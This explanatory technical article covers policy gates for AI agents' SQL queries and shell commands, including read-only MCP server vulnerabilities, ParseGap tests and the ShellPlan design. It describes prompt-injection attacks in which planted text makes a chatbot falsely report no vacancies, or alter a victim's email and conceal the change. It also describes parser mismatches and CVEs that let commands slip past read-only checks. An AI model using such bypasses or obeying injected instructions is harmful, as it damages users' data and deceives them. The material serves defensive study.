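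A policy can also restrict how a query uses a column. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* defines four classes of column. A query may use a *public* column anywhere, a *condition-only* column only in joins and filters, and an *aggregate-only* column only inside `COUNT`, `SUM` or `AVG`. It may not use a *hidden* column at all. If the shop made `orders.total` aggregate-only, the manager's query would still pass, but a query listing individual order amounts would not. However, if a customer has only one order, the sum is the amount of that order. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of inference, or what somebody can piece together from several permitted queries.

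The paper's system blocks forbidden column names before the model can choose them. This is difficult in the manager's query, for example, because the model writes `o.total` before the `FROM` clause establishes which table `o` stands for. A gate that waits for the finished statement can use the whole tree. *GRID* (2026), another system that restricts SQL as the model writes it, includes a proof that no left-to-right filter based on a context-free grammar can enforce column permissions in general. The column-use system works on a simple subset of SQL, without `WITH` clauses or `CASE` expressions, and still validates the statement at the end.

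### Adding row filters and limits

The tree has no condition on the store, so the gate must either refuse the query or add one. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, add such conditions with a nested query. Applied to the shop, this changes one branch of the tree:

```
join
├── table: public.customers, alias c
├── nested SELECT, alias o
│   ├── from: public.orders
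│   └── where: store_id = 14
└── on: o.customer_id = c.id
```

The number 14 comes from the manager's login, so neither the model nor anyone who has tricked it can choose another store. The gate may use `store_id` even though the manager's policy doesn't list that column, because the gate adds its own conditions after checking the columns in the model's query.

Appending `AND store_id = 14` to the existing condition would be simpler but unsafe. SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so if the condition selected orders that were paid or returned, the store filter would apply only to the returned ones. The nested query removes other stores' rows before the rest of the statement can use them.

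The tree has no row limit either, so the gate adds a `LIMIT` node with the value 100. If the query had a limit of 5,000, the gate would lower it to 100. *SQL Query Engine* applies a similar cap of 50 rows by default, and shows the model only three of them to check whether its query worked. Row caps do little to limit the work inside the database, because a query that returns one total may have to read ten years of orders, so the database also needs a time limit.

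The finished query is:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM public.customers AS c
JOIN (
  SELECT * FROM public.orders WHERE store_id = 14
) AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.order_date >= DATE '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
ORDER BY spent DESC
LIMIT 100;
```

The filter also corrects the model's mistake, and the manager gets the best customers of store 14. But this query excludes other stores' customers only because it joins `customers` to the filtered orders. A query on `customers` alone would list everyone who shops with the chain, so that table needs its own filter.

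The gate then generates new SQL text from the tree and sends exactly that text to the database. This removes comments and odd spacing that the gate and the database might parse differently. As a further precaution, the gate can parse its own output and repeat the checks, in case a bug in the rewriting changed the meaning. No other code should change the text after that. The security company Akamai found a server for the Apache Doris database that checked the query and then put an unchecked database name in front of it, so an attacker could supply whole SQL statements as the "name".

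### Refusing a query or rewriting it

Suppose the model had also asked for `c.email`. According to HeimdaLLM, a checker can automatically delete a forbidden column from the output, just as it can add a limit. The manager would get names and amounts, which is probably all they wanted, while a refusal would give them nothing. Fei and Yang make a related complaint about relying on database permissions alone. The database blocks the forbidden query, but the user gets no answer, and the rejection doesn't show whether a different query could have answered the question from permitted data.

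Rewriting a query can fail in a worse way, by producing a wrong answer that looks right. If the manager asks for the whole chain's revenue, the row filter limits the query to store 14, and the assistant may report that store's revenue as the chain's. A filter can also add rows to a result. A query for customers who have never ordered anything looks for customers with no row in `orders`. Once the gate has filtered that table, the query also returns customers who ordered only from other stores. Deleting a forbidden column is safe only in the query's output. Deleting it from a `WHERE` clause removes a condition, which makes a `DELETE` statement delete more rows.

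The column-use paper found that many permitted queries gave wrong results. With the paper's restrictions in force, the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B produced a compliant query that ran for 83% of the questions the policy allowed it to answer on one benchmark, but it got the right result for only 48% of those questions. Because the wrong queries also complied with the policy, a gate would have allowed them.

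A refusal is more useful if the gate reports which rule the query broke and lets the model try again. The same paper tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. When the policy was only in the prompt, 20.4% of the model's responses on the benchmark were queries that broke it. Allowing up to three retries, each with a note on what was wrong, reduced that to 0.5%, and a gate would refuse the remaining queries. The share of questions that got a compliant, working query rose from 58% to 68%, and the model needed only 1.23 calls per question on average. The notes reveal to an attacker which columns exist, so a public chatbot should probably give less detail than an internal tool.

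It makes sense for the shop's program to add row filters and limits automatically, tell the model and the manager when it does, and refuse nearly everything else with a reason. A note such as "these figures cover store 14 only" prevents the revenue mistake.

### Four defences tested together

Pedro and colleagues built their rewriting into LangShield, a set of extensions for the LangChain middleware. LangShield adds three *hooks*, points where a developer's function can inspect or change the text passing through, or stop the request. The hooks run before the application builds the prompt, after the model returns SQL, and before the model receives the query's result.

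They tried it against seven attacks on a chatbot for a job site. Three faced no restrictions in the prompt: dropping tables, changing records and copying the whole users table. Two got round instructions in the prompt, one not to change the database and the other not to read other users' data. The last two hid instructions in job adverts. One made the chatbot falsely report that there were no vacancies, and the other made it change a victim's email address and then run a second query to hide the change.

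| Defence | When it acts | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Preloading the user's own data into the prompt | before the model writes SQL | copying the users table; reading another user's data |
| Checking that the query is a permitted `SELECT` | after the model writes SQL | dropping tables; changing records; getting round the ban on changes; changing the victim's email address |
| Rewriting the query with a row filter | after the model writes SQL | copying the users table; reading another user's data |
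| A second language model that inspects results | before the model reads them | both attacks hidden in job adverts |

Allowing only `SELECT` queries protects the data from changes, and the row filter protects it from unauthorised reading. Neither check stops the false report that there are no jobs, because the query is exactly the one the user needed and the harm comes from text in its result.

The four defences don't deserve equal trust. With preloading, the model skips the database if it finds the answer in its prompt, so the protection depends on the model not querying the table, unless the developer also removes its access. The model that inspects results flagged 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts and missed about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 2%. It also took about 430 milliseconds per result, compared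 with 0.7 milliseconds for a query check and 1.87 milliseconds for a rewrite.

The paper's tests of models' resistance to the attacks are now out of date. They covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period, and every model that could reliably run a chatbot was vulnerable. *Words Become SQL*, a later article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), keeps the same four defences and says that a model's resistance is incidental and no substitute for them. GPT-4 was harder to trick than GPT-3.5, but a determined attacker still succeeded. The article points to restrictions in code instead. One of the five real applications it tested refused all write queries, which ruled out every attack that needed to change data.

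The article also lists published vulnerabilities in frameworks that run model-written SQL with little filtering, though it found few public reports of anyone destroying a customer's database this way. It names formal verification of queries as future work. The earlier paper's first recommendation was to use parameterised queries instead of model-written SQL.

### A second model as the checker

To avoid the effort of writing a policy engine, a developer can give the query and the policy to another language model and ask whether the query complies. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Spider and BIRD, two large sets of questions with matching SQL. It gave each database four roles, from full access to very little. In one arrangement, a single model received the question and the policy, and either wrote a query or refused. In the other, one model wrote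 the query without seeing the policy, and a second model, the *verifier*, decided whether to permit it.

The researchers scored refusals with F1, which penalises both wrongful and missed refusals and reaches 1 when there are neither. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and verified the queries, with no worked examples in the prompt, adding the verifier raised the score from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. The score also varied widely with the choice of verifier. For Spider queries written by GPT-4o-mini, the score was 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1 as verifier and 0.68 with LLaMA 3.1.

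Longer policies undid much of the gain. On BIRD, the verifier wrongly permitted 5.5% of queries when the policy averaged 2,700 characters, 17.3% at around 8,000 characters and 33.0% at around 22,700. A single model with a few worked examples in its prompt wrongly permitted only 19.2% under the longest policies. A large company's permissions could easily exceed 22,700 characters.

The column-use paper tested the same arrangement again with three small open models, each checking its own queries. Between 0.48% and 28.76% of all requests ended in a forbidden query. The paper attributes this to a verifier's tendency to miss violations that the same model has just made when writing the query. The second call also increased the amount of text the models had to process, in some cases roughly doubling it.

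Most of these models are small or old. Stronger ones make fewer mistakes, but when Fei and Yang put the role's permissions in the prompt, every model they tested wrote queries that violated them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models reasoned correctly that they should refuse, then wrote the forbidden query. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should continue to enforce permissions with deterministic checks.

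There's little reason to use a model for this comparison, even if models become very accurate. If the parser has found the right five columns, a few lines of code can check correctly every time whether they all appear on the list. A model is more useful for questions that can't be answered from the tree. It could have compared the manager's request with the query and detected that the query didn't reflect the word "our".

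### How read-only checks have failed

Many gates have a simpler task than the shop's. They only have to let an agent read a database and stop it from changing anything. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways around a series of these read-only checks, most of them in MCP servers. The flaws fall into a few types, each corresponding to a step the gate skipped or did badly.

The simplest checks match a query's text without parsing it. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws (also numbered CVE-2025-59333), describes a server from ExecuteAutomation whose read-only tool checked only that the text began with "select". More elaborate patterns can also fail. *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that comments inside a statement could get it past the read-only check in AWS's MCP server for MySQL. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788*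 (2026), a copy of the official record, the pattern did not treat a comment as a space, although the database does. AWS fixed the check in version 1.0.23. A parser for the database's SQL dialect avoids this kind of mismatch.

Other gates miss a second statement in the same string. The ExecuteAutomation server also had this problem because its database driver accepted several statements in one string, but its gate checked only the start. ProxySQL, a proxy for MySQL, offered agents a read-only tool that combined a weak denylist with a connection that allowed several statements. Sawicki, who reported the ProxySQL flaw, writes in *CVE-2026-48774* that version 4.0.9 corrects it.

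Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL ran the model's text inside a read-only transaction, in which the database itself refuses to write. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the text could contain one statement that ended the transaction and another that then ran without the read-only restriction. The fix sends the text as a prepared statement, which can hold only one statement, and opens a new session for each call. A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Anthropic corrected its source code in May 2025 and retired the server, but the published package never received the fix, and in August people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

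Incomplete denylists are a third problem. AWS's server for PostgreSQL looked for forbidden keywords, and AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) states that the list had gaps that let crafted SQL change data. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* says that one of the missing entries was a function that changes settings. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a more serious gap in the same server, whose default read-only mode allowed a form of PostgreSQL's `COPY` command that passes data to a program on the database's host. An attacker could use it to run operating-system commands there. AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7, released in June 2026, more than two months before the bulletins. PostgreSQL has hundreds of built-in functions and extensions add more, so an allowlist of statement types and functions is a more lasting fix than a longer denylist.

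Even a gate with a parser and an allowlist can fail if it doesn't inspect the whole parse tree. Postgres MCP Pro has a restricted mode that checks function names against an allowlist. But PostgreSQL's parser uses one type of node for an ordinary function call and another for a function in the `FROM` clause, where it supplies rows like a table. Version 0.3.0 permitted the second type without checking the function name in it, so a query could call functions that read files on the server (OSV, *CVE-2026-85620*, 2026; Forkast, 2026). The flaw has a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) listed neither a corrected version nor any known attack as of 2 December 2026.

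Miggo's *CVE-2026-30860* describes the same kind of error in another validator, which had no code for arrays and row expressions and therefore skipped whatever they contained. The cure is to refuse by default at every node:

```
check(node):
    if node.type is not in ALLOWED_NODE_TYPES: refuse
    if node names a function not in ALLOWED_FUNCTIONS: refuse
    for each child of node: check(child)
```

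The programmer now has to list each node type before the gate will accept it. If the programmer forgets one, the gate refuses valid queries, which somebody will report, instead of leaving a hole that nobody notices. The test for function names still has to cover every node type that can contain a function name, so the programmer has to be careful when adding a type to the list.

The last type of failure comes from a `SELECT` that calls functions with side effects, which can change data or end another user's session. In the demonstration that OSV reproduces, a researcher used the ExecuteAutomation server's read-only tool to stop another user's long-running query. A read-only transaction doesn't prevent this, because ending a session changes no data. The gate needs an allowlist of functions, and the administrator should also revoke the account's permission to run dangerous functions.

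Nearly all of these gaps matter much less for catching a model's own mistakes than for stopping attackers. An agent that wrongly decides to delete some orders will usually write a plain `DELETE`, which even a check on the first word would block. The most likely exception is several statements in one string, because a model may well write a query and a clean-up command together.

### The database role behind the gate

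HeimdaLLM's guide ranks parsing and rules above database permissions. It calls static analysis "theoretically complete", meaning that a good enough checker could stop every unsafe query. It gives the same rating to one other method, giving each user a separate copy of the database that contains only the data they may see. The guide is right that read-only accounts don't restrict reading. But the guide comes from the makers of a checker, and in each of the flaws above, a checker fell short of what was possible in theory.

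AWS gives the opposite ranking, and its reasoning is more convincing for protection against damage. It describes the MySQL server's read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary. In both PostgreSQL bulletins, it calls least privilege, enforced through a dedicated database role, the "strongest control". The `COPY` flaw supports this ranking, since it could be exploited only where the server connected as a superuser or with a role that could run programs on the host.

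AWS advises giving a read-only agent permission to connect, to use the schemas it needs and to select from them, and making its role's transactions read-only by default. An agent that writes should get only the insert, update and delete privileges it needs, on particular tables. No agent should connect as a superuser, because superusers bypass row-level security and can read stored credentials and end other sessions.

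A narrow role doesn't stop every unwanted query. Datadog Security Labs showed that a user with few privileges could still change a session's time limit on a shared connection, making other people's queries fail. A role also doesn't restrict a query to store 14, the one the manager meant, unless the administrator has set up row-level security as well. AWS therefore recommends keeping the gate's denylist alongside the role, so that the role's privileges limit what a query can do if the denylist misses it.

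## Why is a shell command hard to check before it runs?

A SQL gate can check every name in a query against the database's schema, but shell commands have no comparable reference. A *shell* is a program that reads a line of text and starts the program named in it. For example, `ls reports` starts `ls`, which lists files. Coding agents use Bash, the usual shell on Linux, to search projects, run tests and install software. Bash can start thousands of programs, and each has its own rules for what its arguments mean.

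Most coding agents let some commands run at once and ask the user about the rest. The usual gate works like this:

1. The model proposes a command as a string of text.
2. A checker parses the string and splits it into simple commands, for instance at `&&`, `;` or `|`.
3. It compares each simple command with a list of rules and decides to allow it, ask the user or refuse.
4. If the answer is "allow", the agent's software hands the original string to a shell.
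5. The shell parses the string again, by its own grammar, and starts the programs.

OpenAI's *Rules*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, describes a case where a user has allowed `git add` and the model proposes `git add . && rm -rf /`. The second half would delete everything on the machine. Codex splits the line into two commands and, because the rule covers only the first, doesn't run the line automatically. Anthropic's Claude Code also splits commands, and it removes wrappers such as `timeout 30` to identify the program they run. It applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

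### What the first word leaves out

Suppose that the invented shop's coding agent proposes this:

```
sort $FILES | head -n 3
```

`sort` puts lines in order, and `head -n 3` prints the first three. `$FILES` is a variable, which the shell replaces with its current value. The result depends on that value:

| Value of `FILES` | What the command does |
|---|---|
| `names.txt` | prints the first three names in the alphabet |
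| `north.txt south.txt` | combines two files and prints the first three lines |
| `-r names.txt` | sorts backwards and prints the last three names |
| `-o sorted.txt names.txt` | writes a new file and prints nothing |

The text is the same in all four rows. A rule that allows `sort` and `head` because they only read files would wrongly allow the last one.

Programmers call this replacement *word expansion*. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes its four stages in shells that follow POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. The shell first fills in variables, home directories, arithmetic and the output of nested commands. It then splits the result at spaces, which is why one variable became two file names in the second row. Next it replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files, and finally it removes quotation marks. If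 the agent had written `"$FILES"` in quotes, the shell would have skipped the splitting, and `sort` would have looked for a single file called "north.txt south.txt".

File names can also change what a command does. In a folder that contains a file called `-r`, the command `sort *` sorts in reverse, because the shell replaces `*` with the file names and `sort` reads `-r` as an option. Claude Code therefore asks the user before it runs `sort`, `find`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted pattern. Codex is more cautious and splits a script into separate commands only if it is made of plain words. If a script contains a variable or a pattern, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as one unit.

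A shell command's effect can depend on things outside its text. A git repository can contain settings that make git start other programs, so even running `git status` in an unfamiliar project may run somebody else's code. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, lists four conditions that a `git status` command should meet before a gate treats it as read-only. One is that the command doesn't also change directory.

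Expansion can also turn an honest script into a disaster. The Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store, contained this line:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Steam's Linux launch script contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which was supposed to empty Steam's own folder. The script worked out the folder's location from the path the user typed to start it. If the user started it from inside the folder, without a path, that step failed and left `STEAMROOT` empty. The shell then expanded the line to `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user is able to delete. The line looks like a deletion inside one named folder, and a check can't detect the danger without the variable's value.

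In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues present SaSh, a tool that finds such errors without running the script. SaSh steps through the script using symbols in place of unknown values. At the `cd` command that failed in Steam's script, it checks what happens next both if the command succeeds and if it fails. SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts, 97 of them within a second, and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. ShellCheck, the standard tool, looks for suspicious patterns of text and found 42 of the bugs.

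SaSh gets these results partly by assuming that commands succeed unless the script itself allows for failure, and by reporting only what goes wrong even in favourable conditions. Lazarek and colleagues explain that a hostile environment could make almost any deletion dangerous, so a tool that warned about every possibility would warn about nearly everything. SaSh's approach suits finding a model's unintentional mistakes, but not defending against someone who chooses the file names and variables.

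### When the gate and the shell disagree

Security researchers knew about parser mismatches long before coding agents existed. In request smuggling, a well-known attack on websites, a proxy and the server behind it differ on where one web request ends and the next begins, so the server acts on a request that the proxy never checked. Parser mismatches have also affected intrusion detectors, programs that read security certificates, and the AWS read-only check that a comment could defeat.

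Shell commands are particularly hard to check before they run because there is no single correct interpretation of the shell language for a checker to copy. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places where the shell-related parts of the POSIX standard leave behaviour "unspecified" and 17 where they leave it "undefined". Their formal model followed the standard more closely than any of the seven shells they compared it with, and they found bugs in four of those shells, including Bash, while building it.

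Joshi proposes checking each command with two parsers. The gate lets a command run without asking only if a strict parser accepts it, and that parser accepts only a small grammar that the gate can interpret exactly. The gate refuses a command if a permissive parser finds anything that might be dangerous. One parser can't do both jobs, because approving a command requires interpreting it exactly, while refusing one requires a broad search for possible danger. The advice is sensible but hard to follow. In Joshi's own software, it turned out that some commands could run without asking even though the gate couldn't interpret them exactly.

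Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, gives the failure an exact definition. Let $s$ be a command string and $\sigma$ the state of the machine, meaning its files and environment variables. $\mathrm{Eff}(s,\sigma)$ is the set of effects that follow when Bash runs $s$ with no sandbox: the programs that start and the lasting changes to files. The string is *active* if the policy prohibits at least one of these effects. A gate $G$ parses the string and applies its rules to the result:

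$$\delta_G(s) = \mathrm{rules}_G(\mathrm{parse}_G(s)) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{deny}\}.$$

A *violation* occurs when $s$ is active and the gate allows it ($\delta_G(s) = \text{allow}$). Whether the gate missed an action is judged by what happened on the machine. A dangerous-looking string that Bash rejects as a syntax error has no effects, so blocking it does not count in the gate's favor.

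Li traces violations to three places where approval and execution come apart:

- **Parsing.** The checker and Bash divide the text into different commands or words. The checker may find one harmless command where Bash finds two.
- **The program's arguments.** The checker and Bash agree about the words, but the program does something with them that the rule didn't anticipate, as `sort` does when it writes a file.
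- **Confinement.** The user has chosen an operating-system *sandbox*, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach. The gate's decision changes the sandbox, and an effect that it would have prevented goes ahead.

### Eight coding agents and a real shell

Li built the test program ParseGap on this definition to cover Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI. It does not cover Claude Code, and Li left out closed products whose terms forbid automated testing. ParseGap sent each string to the agent's own unmodified checker for a verdict and also ran it in Bash, inside a container with no network and a freshly reset project folder. Monitors recorded every program that started and every lasting change to the files they watched. The policy allowed only reading, through 18 programs for inspecting files, six git commands and restricted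 forms of `find` and `sed`.

One of the six attack collections, with 405 of the 4,174 active cases, varied the shell's syntax. Mistral Vibe's checker allowed 1.5% of those 405 cases, and Roo Code's allowed 55.8%. Five of the agents use tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library, and four of those five allowed 4% or less. But agents that share a parser also share its defects. A defect in tree-sitter's Bash grammar caused both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI to miss a second command, so their rules forbidding that command could not match it.

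Good parsing helped much less with arguments. In another collection of 55 cases, the commands used only approved programs, and the harm came from options that write to a file or start another program, or from variables set in front of the command. Six of the eight checkers allowed between 39 and 47 of these. Codex, which allowed 3% of the syntax cases, allowed 39 of the 55. Mistral Vibe has hand-written guards for 15 programs and still allowed 20. Continue did best, allowing 9, but it would also have asked the user before running 384 of 564 read-only steps in recorded agent sessions.

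Li sorted all the failures into 17 root causes. Seven concern parsing, and five concern arguments, environment variables or redirected output. Two are in Codex's sandboxing and its classifier for dangerous commands. Another is in Qwen Code, where a user's rule allowing a command could override an earlier check that required the user's approval. The remaining two are default settings that permit nearly everything when no user is present.

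To test whether these gaps matter in the finished products, Li ran all eight with two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 16 combinations produced prohibited effects, 14 of them despite rules the tester had configured to prevent those effects. With those rules in place, GPT-5.6 Luna produced a prohibited effect in 32 of 33 trials and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 24 of 33. In most of DeepSeek's other nine trials, the model declined to issue the command. The gates stopped a command in its original form only twice in the 66 trials.

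These trials show that attackers can use these gaps, but not how often they will, because most of the prompts asked for the test command directly. In a smaller set of trials, the instructions were in a project's README file, and both agents tested this way carried out at least some of them. Li reported the new flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details of unfixed ones. Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects, so the flaws in those two probably won't be fixed.

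### Parsing once and leaving out the shell

Li's solution, ShellPlan, removes the second parse. It turns the string into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then runs that same plan itself instead of passing the text to a shell.

The first step is a compiler for a strict subset of Bash. It accepts simple commands, sequences, conditions and pipelines, along with variables, file patterns and nested commands. The name of each program must stand in the text as a fixed word. If the compiler meets anything outside the subset, it refers the command to the user. From the shop's command it would build roughly this:

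```
pipeline
├── program: sort
│   └── argument: value of FILES, split at spaces
└── program: head
    ├── option: -n 3
    └── input: output of sort
```

ShellPlan then checks each program against a *positive specification*, an allowlist of the options and the number of file names that the program may receive. It has specifications for 20 common programs. ShellPlan refuses any option that isn't in the specification, including options the specification's author didn't know about. The specification for `sort`, for example, omits the option that writes to a file. For git, ShellPlan also inspects the repository's settings and proceeds only if all of them are on a list of harmless ones.

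The value of `FILES` is not yet known, so ShellPlan repeats the check when it reaches the `sort` step. It expands the variable and applies the specification to the actual arguments. If they pass, it starts `sort` through `execve`, the operating system's call for running a program with a given list of arguments. The command runs with any of the first three values in the table above, but ShellPlan stops at the fourth because it contains the output option.

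The design needs both the single parse and the specifications. An early version that parsed only once but had no specifications still allowed 32 of the 55 argument cases.

Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan. According to the first, *single interpretation*, a command that ShellPlan doesn't approve starts none of its programs and opens none of the files to which it would redirect output. If ShellPlan approves the command, every process it starts is either a step of the plan that has passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only queries it uses for checking. No part of the original string reaches a shell.

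The second theorem, *effect containment*, limits what the approved programs can do. If every program in the plan has a specification, the only processes are the plan's steps, the fixed queries and helpers that the machine's trusted configuration names. The only files written, apart from any that those helpers write, are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from `sort`, and an index that git refreshes when it reports a status. This depends on two assumptions:

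- The attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files in the project folder. The environment variables, the installed programs and the configuration outside that folder are trustworthy.
- Each program behaves as its specification describes.

Li tested the second assumption on particular versions of the programs. A first round found nine errors in the specifications. After that, they were right for all 1,213 options about whether the option takes the next word as its value. An update to any of these programs could still make the assumption false. The theorem excludes test runners and build tools, which exist to run a project's own code. It covers writing files and starting programs but not reading files, so an approved `cat` may still display a private key from elsewhere on the disk.

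### What the stricter gate costs

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 active attacks. Li then compared it with other gates while ten models worked on 9 attack tasks and 10 harmless ones each:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
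| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Losing 19 tasks in a hundred is a lot, but the larger models lost few. Six frontier models completed all 36 standard development tasks with ShellPlan, as they did with no gate. They lost 4 of 24 tasks in which the prompt deliberately asked for syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33 with no gate, because they were worse at finding another way to write a refused command. No user was present to approve commands, so each referral to the user counted as a refusal. With a user present, more tasks would succeed, but there would be more interruptions.

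The zeros call for caution because Li wrote both the gate and most of the attacks, and had already repaired 14 security flaws that two rounds of review found in earlier versions before freezing the one tested here. Commands that Li didn't write therefore provide stronger evidence. Li set the questions in advance and replayed 60 recorded agent sessions from 24 software projects. In the 48 sessions from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan approved 343 of 456 read-only steps. None of the commands it approved broke the read-only policy, apart from git's index refreshes, which the second assumption permits.

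In the other 12 sessions, from an agent called OpenHands, ShellPlan approved none of the 108 commands. Every one began by changing into the project's directory with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Over all 60 sessions, `cd` and `nl`, which numbers lines, caused nine-tenths of the referrals, so adding support for both might fix most of the problem. But ShellPlan approved only 28.5% of a collection of 1,523 commands that people wrote for many purposes.

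When Li extended the policy to permit pytest, a tool that runs a project's tests, 44 of 398 approved commands had prohibited effects, and pytest caused them all. An agent isn't much use to a programmer unless it can run tests, but permission to run them also lets it run any code in the project.

ShellPlan also expands text itself instead of leaving that to the shell, and it can make mistakes. For 343 commands from the recorded sessions, its output matched Bash's byte for byte. In the other collection, it didn't give a nested command inside a pipeline the input that Bash would have supplied, so it printed an incomplete line. Nothing harmful ran, but an agent that acts on wrong output may make a mistake at the next step.

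Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, extends the idea with a gate that checks a structured description of an action, covering what it does, to which files, in which area of the disk and with which program. Agents can submit this description directly, which avoids the need to parse shell text. Of 65 test actions, 25 had effects outside their permitted area without the gate, and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless actions. But Jing reports that it can't carry information from one statement to the next, which is also ShellPlan's difficulty with `cd`, and that it doesn't account for effects outside the file system. The deletion of PocketOS's storage volume through a web request was such an effect.

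### Why approval shouldn't switch off the sandbox

The operating system applies a sandbox to what a process tries to do, so the sandbox works equally well on a command that the gate has misread. In Li's tests, Codex's read-only sandbox prevented every lasting file change in the 55 argument cases.

OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval policy as two layers of security. The sandbox determines what a command can do, and the policy determines when Codex has to ask. But the layers are connected, because an `allow` rule in Codex lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user who starts Codex in read-only mode and then allows a few harmless-looking programs, perhaps to see fewer prompts, therefore exempts those programs from read-only mode. In the same 55 cases, with such rules in place, 39 commands were approved to run with no sandbox, and live sessions confirmed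 this result.

Li classes this as a defect, although OpenAI documents the behaviour plainly. Either way, it's a poor arrangement, because the checker's mistake also removes the sandbox, whereas two independent layers fail only when both are wrong about the same command. A user with both layers therefore had less protection than one who relied on the sandbox and wrote no rules. A match on a program's name is far too weak as evidence of harmlessness to justify lifting the limits on what a command can reach.

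When Claude Code's sandbox is on, most commands run inside it without a prompt by default, though rules that deny or ask about particular commands still apply. If Claude Code misreads a command, the user may not see a prompt they should have seen, but the sandbox still limits what the command can do. Anthropic warns that a rule denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the model can start the same program in another way, and recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold.

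Some commands need to run outside the sandbox, for example to install a package from a server it blocks. Joshi recommends asking the user each time and applying a saved approval only to a byte-for-byte identical command. Joshi also recommends keeping the sandbox on in modes that skip all prompts. The tools Joshi tested that have such a mode turn the sandbox off in it, so an injected instruction runs with all the user's permissions.

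The sandbox can't replace the approval step either. It limits where a process may write and connect, but doesn't check whether the user wanted the change. When Li put Codex in the mode that lets it edit a project, the sandbox protected git's internal files and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as designed. If one of those changes had deleted a week's work, only a check on the command could have stopped it.

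## What can be known about generated program code without running it?

A shell command often does little more than start a program, and the effects then depend on that program's code. Agents write much of this code themselves. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder may write a short Python script that reads some files and deletes things based on their contents. A gate that receives a script's full text can sometimes work out whether the script would delete anything, but no checker can do this for every script.

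### Why no checker is always right

Suppose that somebody sells a function called `deletes_data`. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns `True` if running the program would delete data and `False` if it wouldn't. A programmer could then write this:

```python
source = open(__file__).read()

if deletes_data(source):
    print("Nothing to do.")
else:
    delete_orders()
```

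The first line reads the program's own text, and the second passes that text to the checker. If the checker returns `True`, the program prints a message and deletes nothing. If it returns `False`, the program deletes the orders, so the checker is wrong either way. Its maker could add a special case for this program, but the same trick works on the new checker.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting data or sending an email. No checker can correctly determine, for all programs, whether they have such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a checker can always determine whether a program contains the word `remove`.

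Agents don't normally write programs like the one above, and the theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly all the programs they do write. It is also decidable whether a program deletes anything within a time limit, such as its first 30 seconds, because the checker can simulate that period. But that amounts to running the program, and the simulation needs the same files and the same replies from other systems as the real run.

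A checker that doesn't run the program has to estimate. Let $B(p)$ be the set of actions that program $p$ could take on some run, and let $A(p)$ be the checker's estimate of that set. Rice's theorem rules out a checker with $A(p) = B(p)$ for every program, which leaves two options:

- **Estimate too much**, so that $B(p) \subseteq A(p)$. If the estimate contains no deletion, the program can't delete anything. The gate refuses every program that it can't show to be safe, including many harmless ones.
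- **Estimate too little**, so that $A(p) \subseteq B(p)$. Every deletion that the checker reports could really happen, but it may overlook others. The gate makes fewer false refusals and misses some harmful actions.

ShellPlan takes the first option for shell commands, and SaSh leans towards the second. Many practical tools follow neither strictly. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL, a widely used analyser, raises false alarms where it overestimates and misses flaws that depend on particular values or on the path taken through the program.

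### Following a file path through a script

Suppose that the invented shop's agent has to delete one store's exported sales file for November. It writes:

```python
import os, sys

EXPORTS = "/srv/shop/exports"

store = sys.argv[1]
name = "2026-11" + ".csv"
path = os.path.join(EXPORTS, store, name)
os.remove(path)
```

`sys.argv[1]` is the first word after the script's name on the command line. If that word is `14`, the script deletes `/srv/shop/exports/14/2026-11.csv`.

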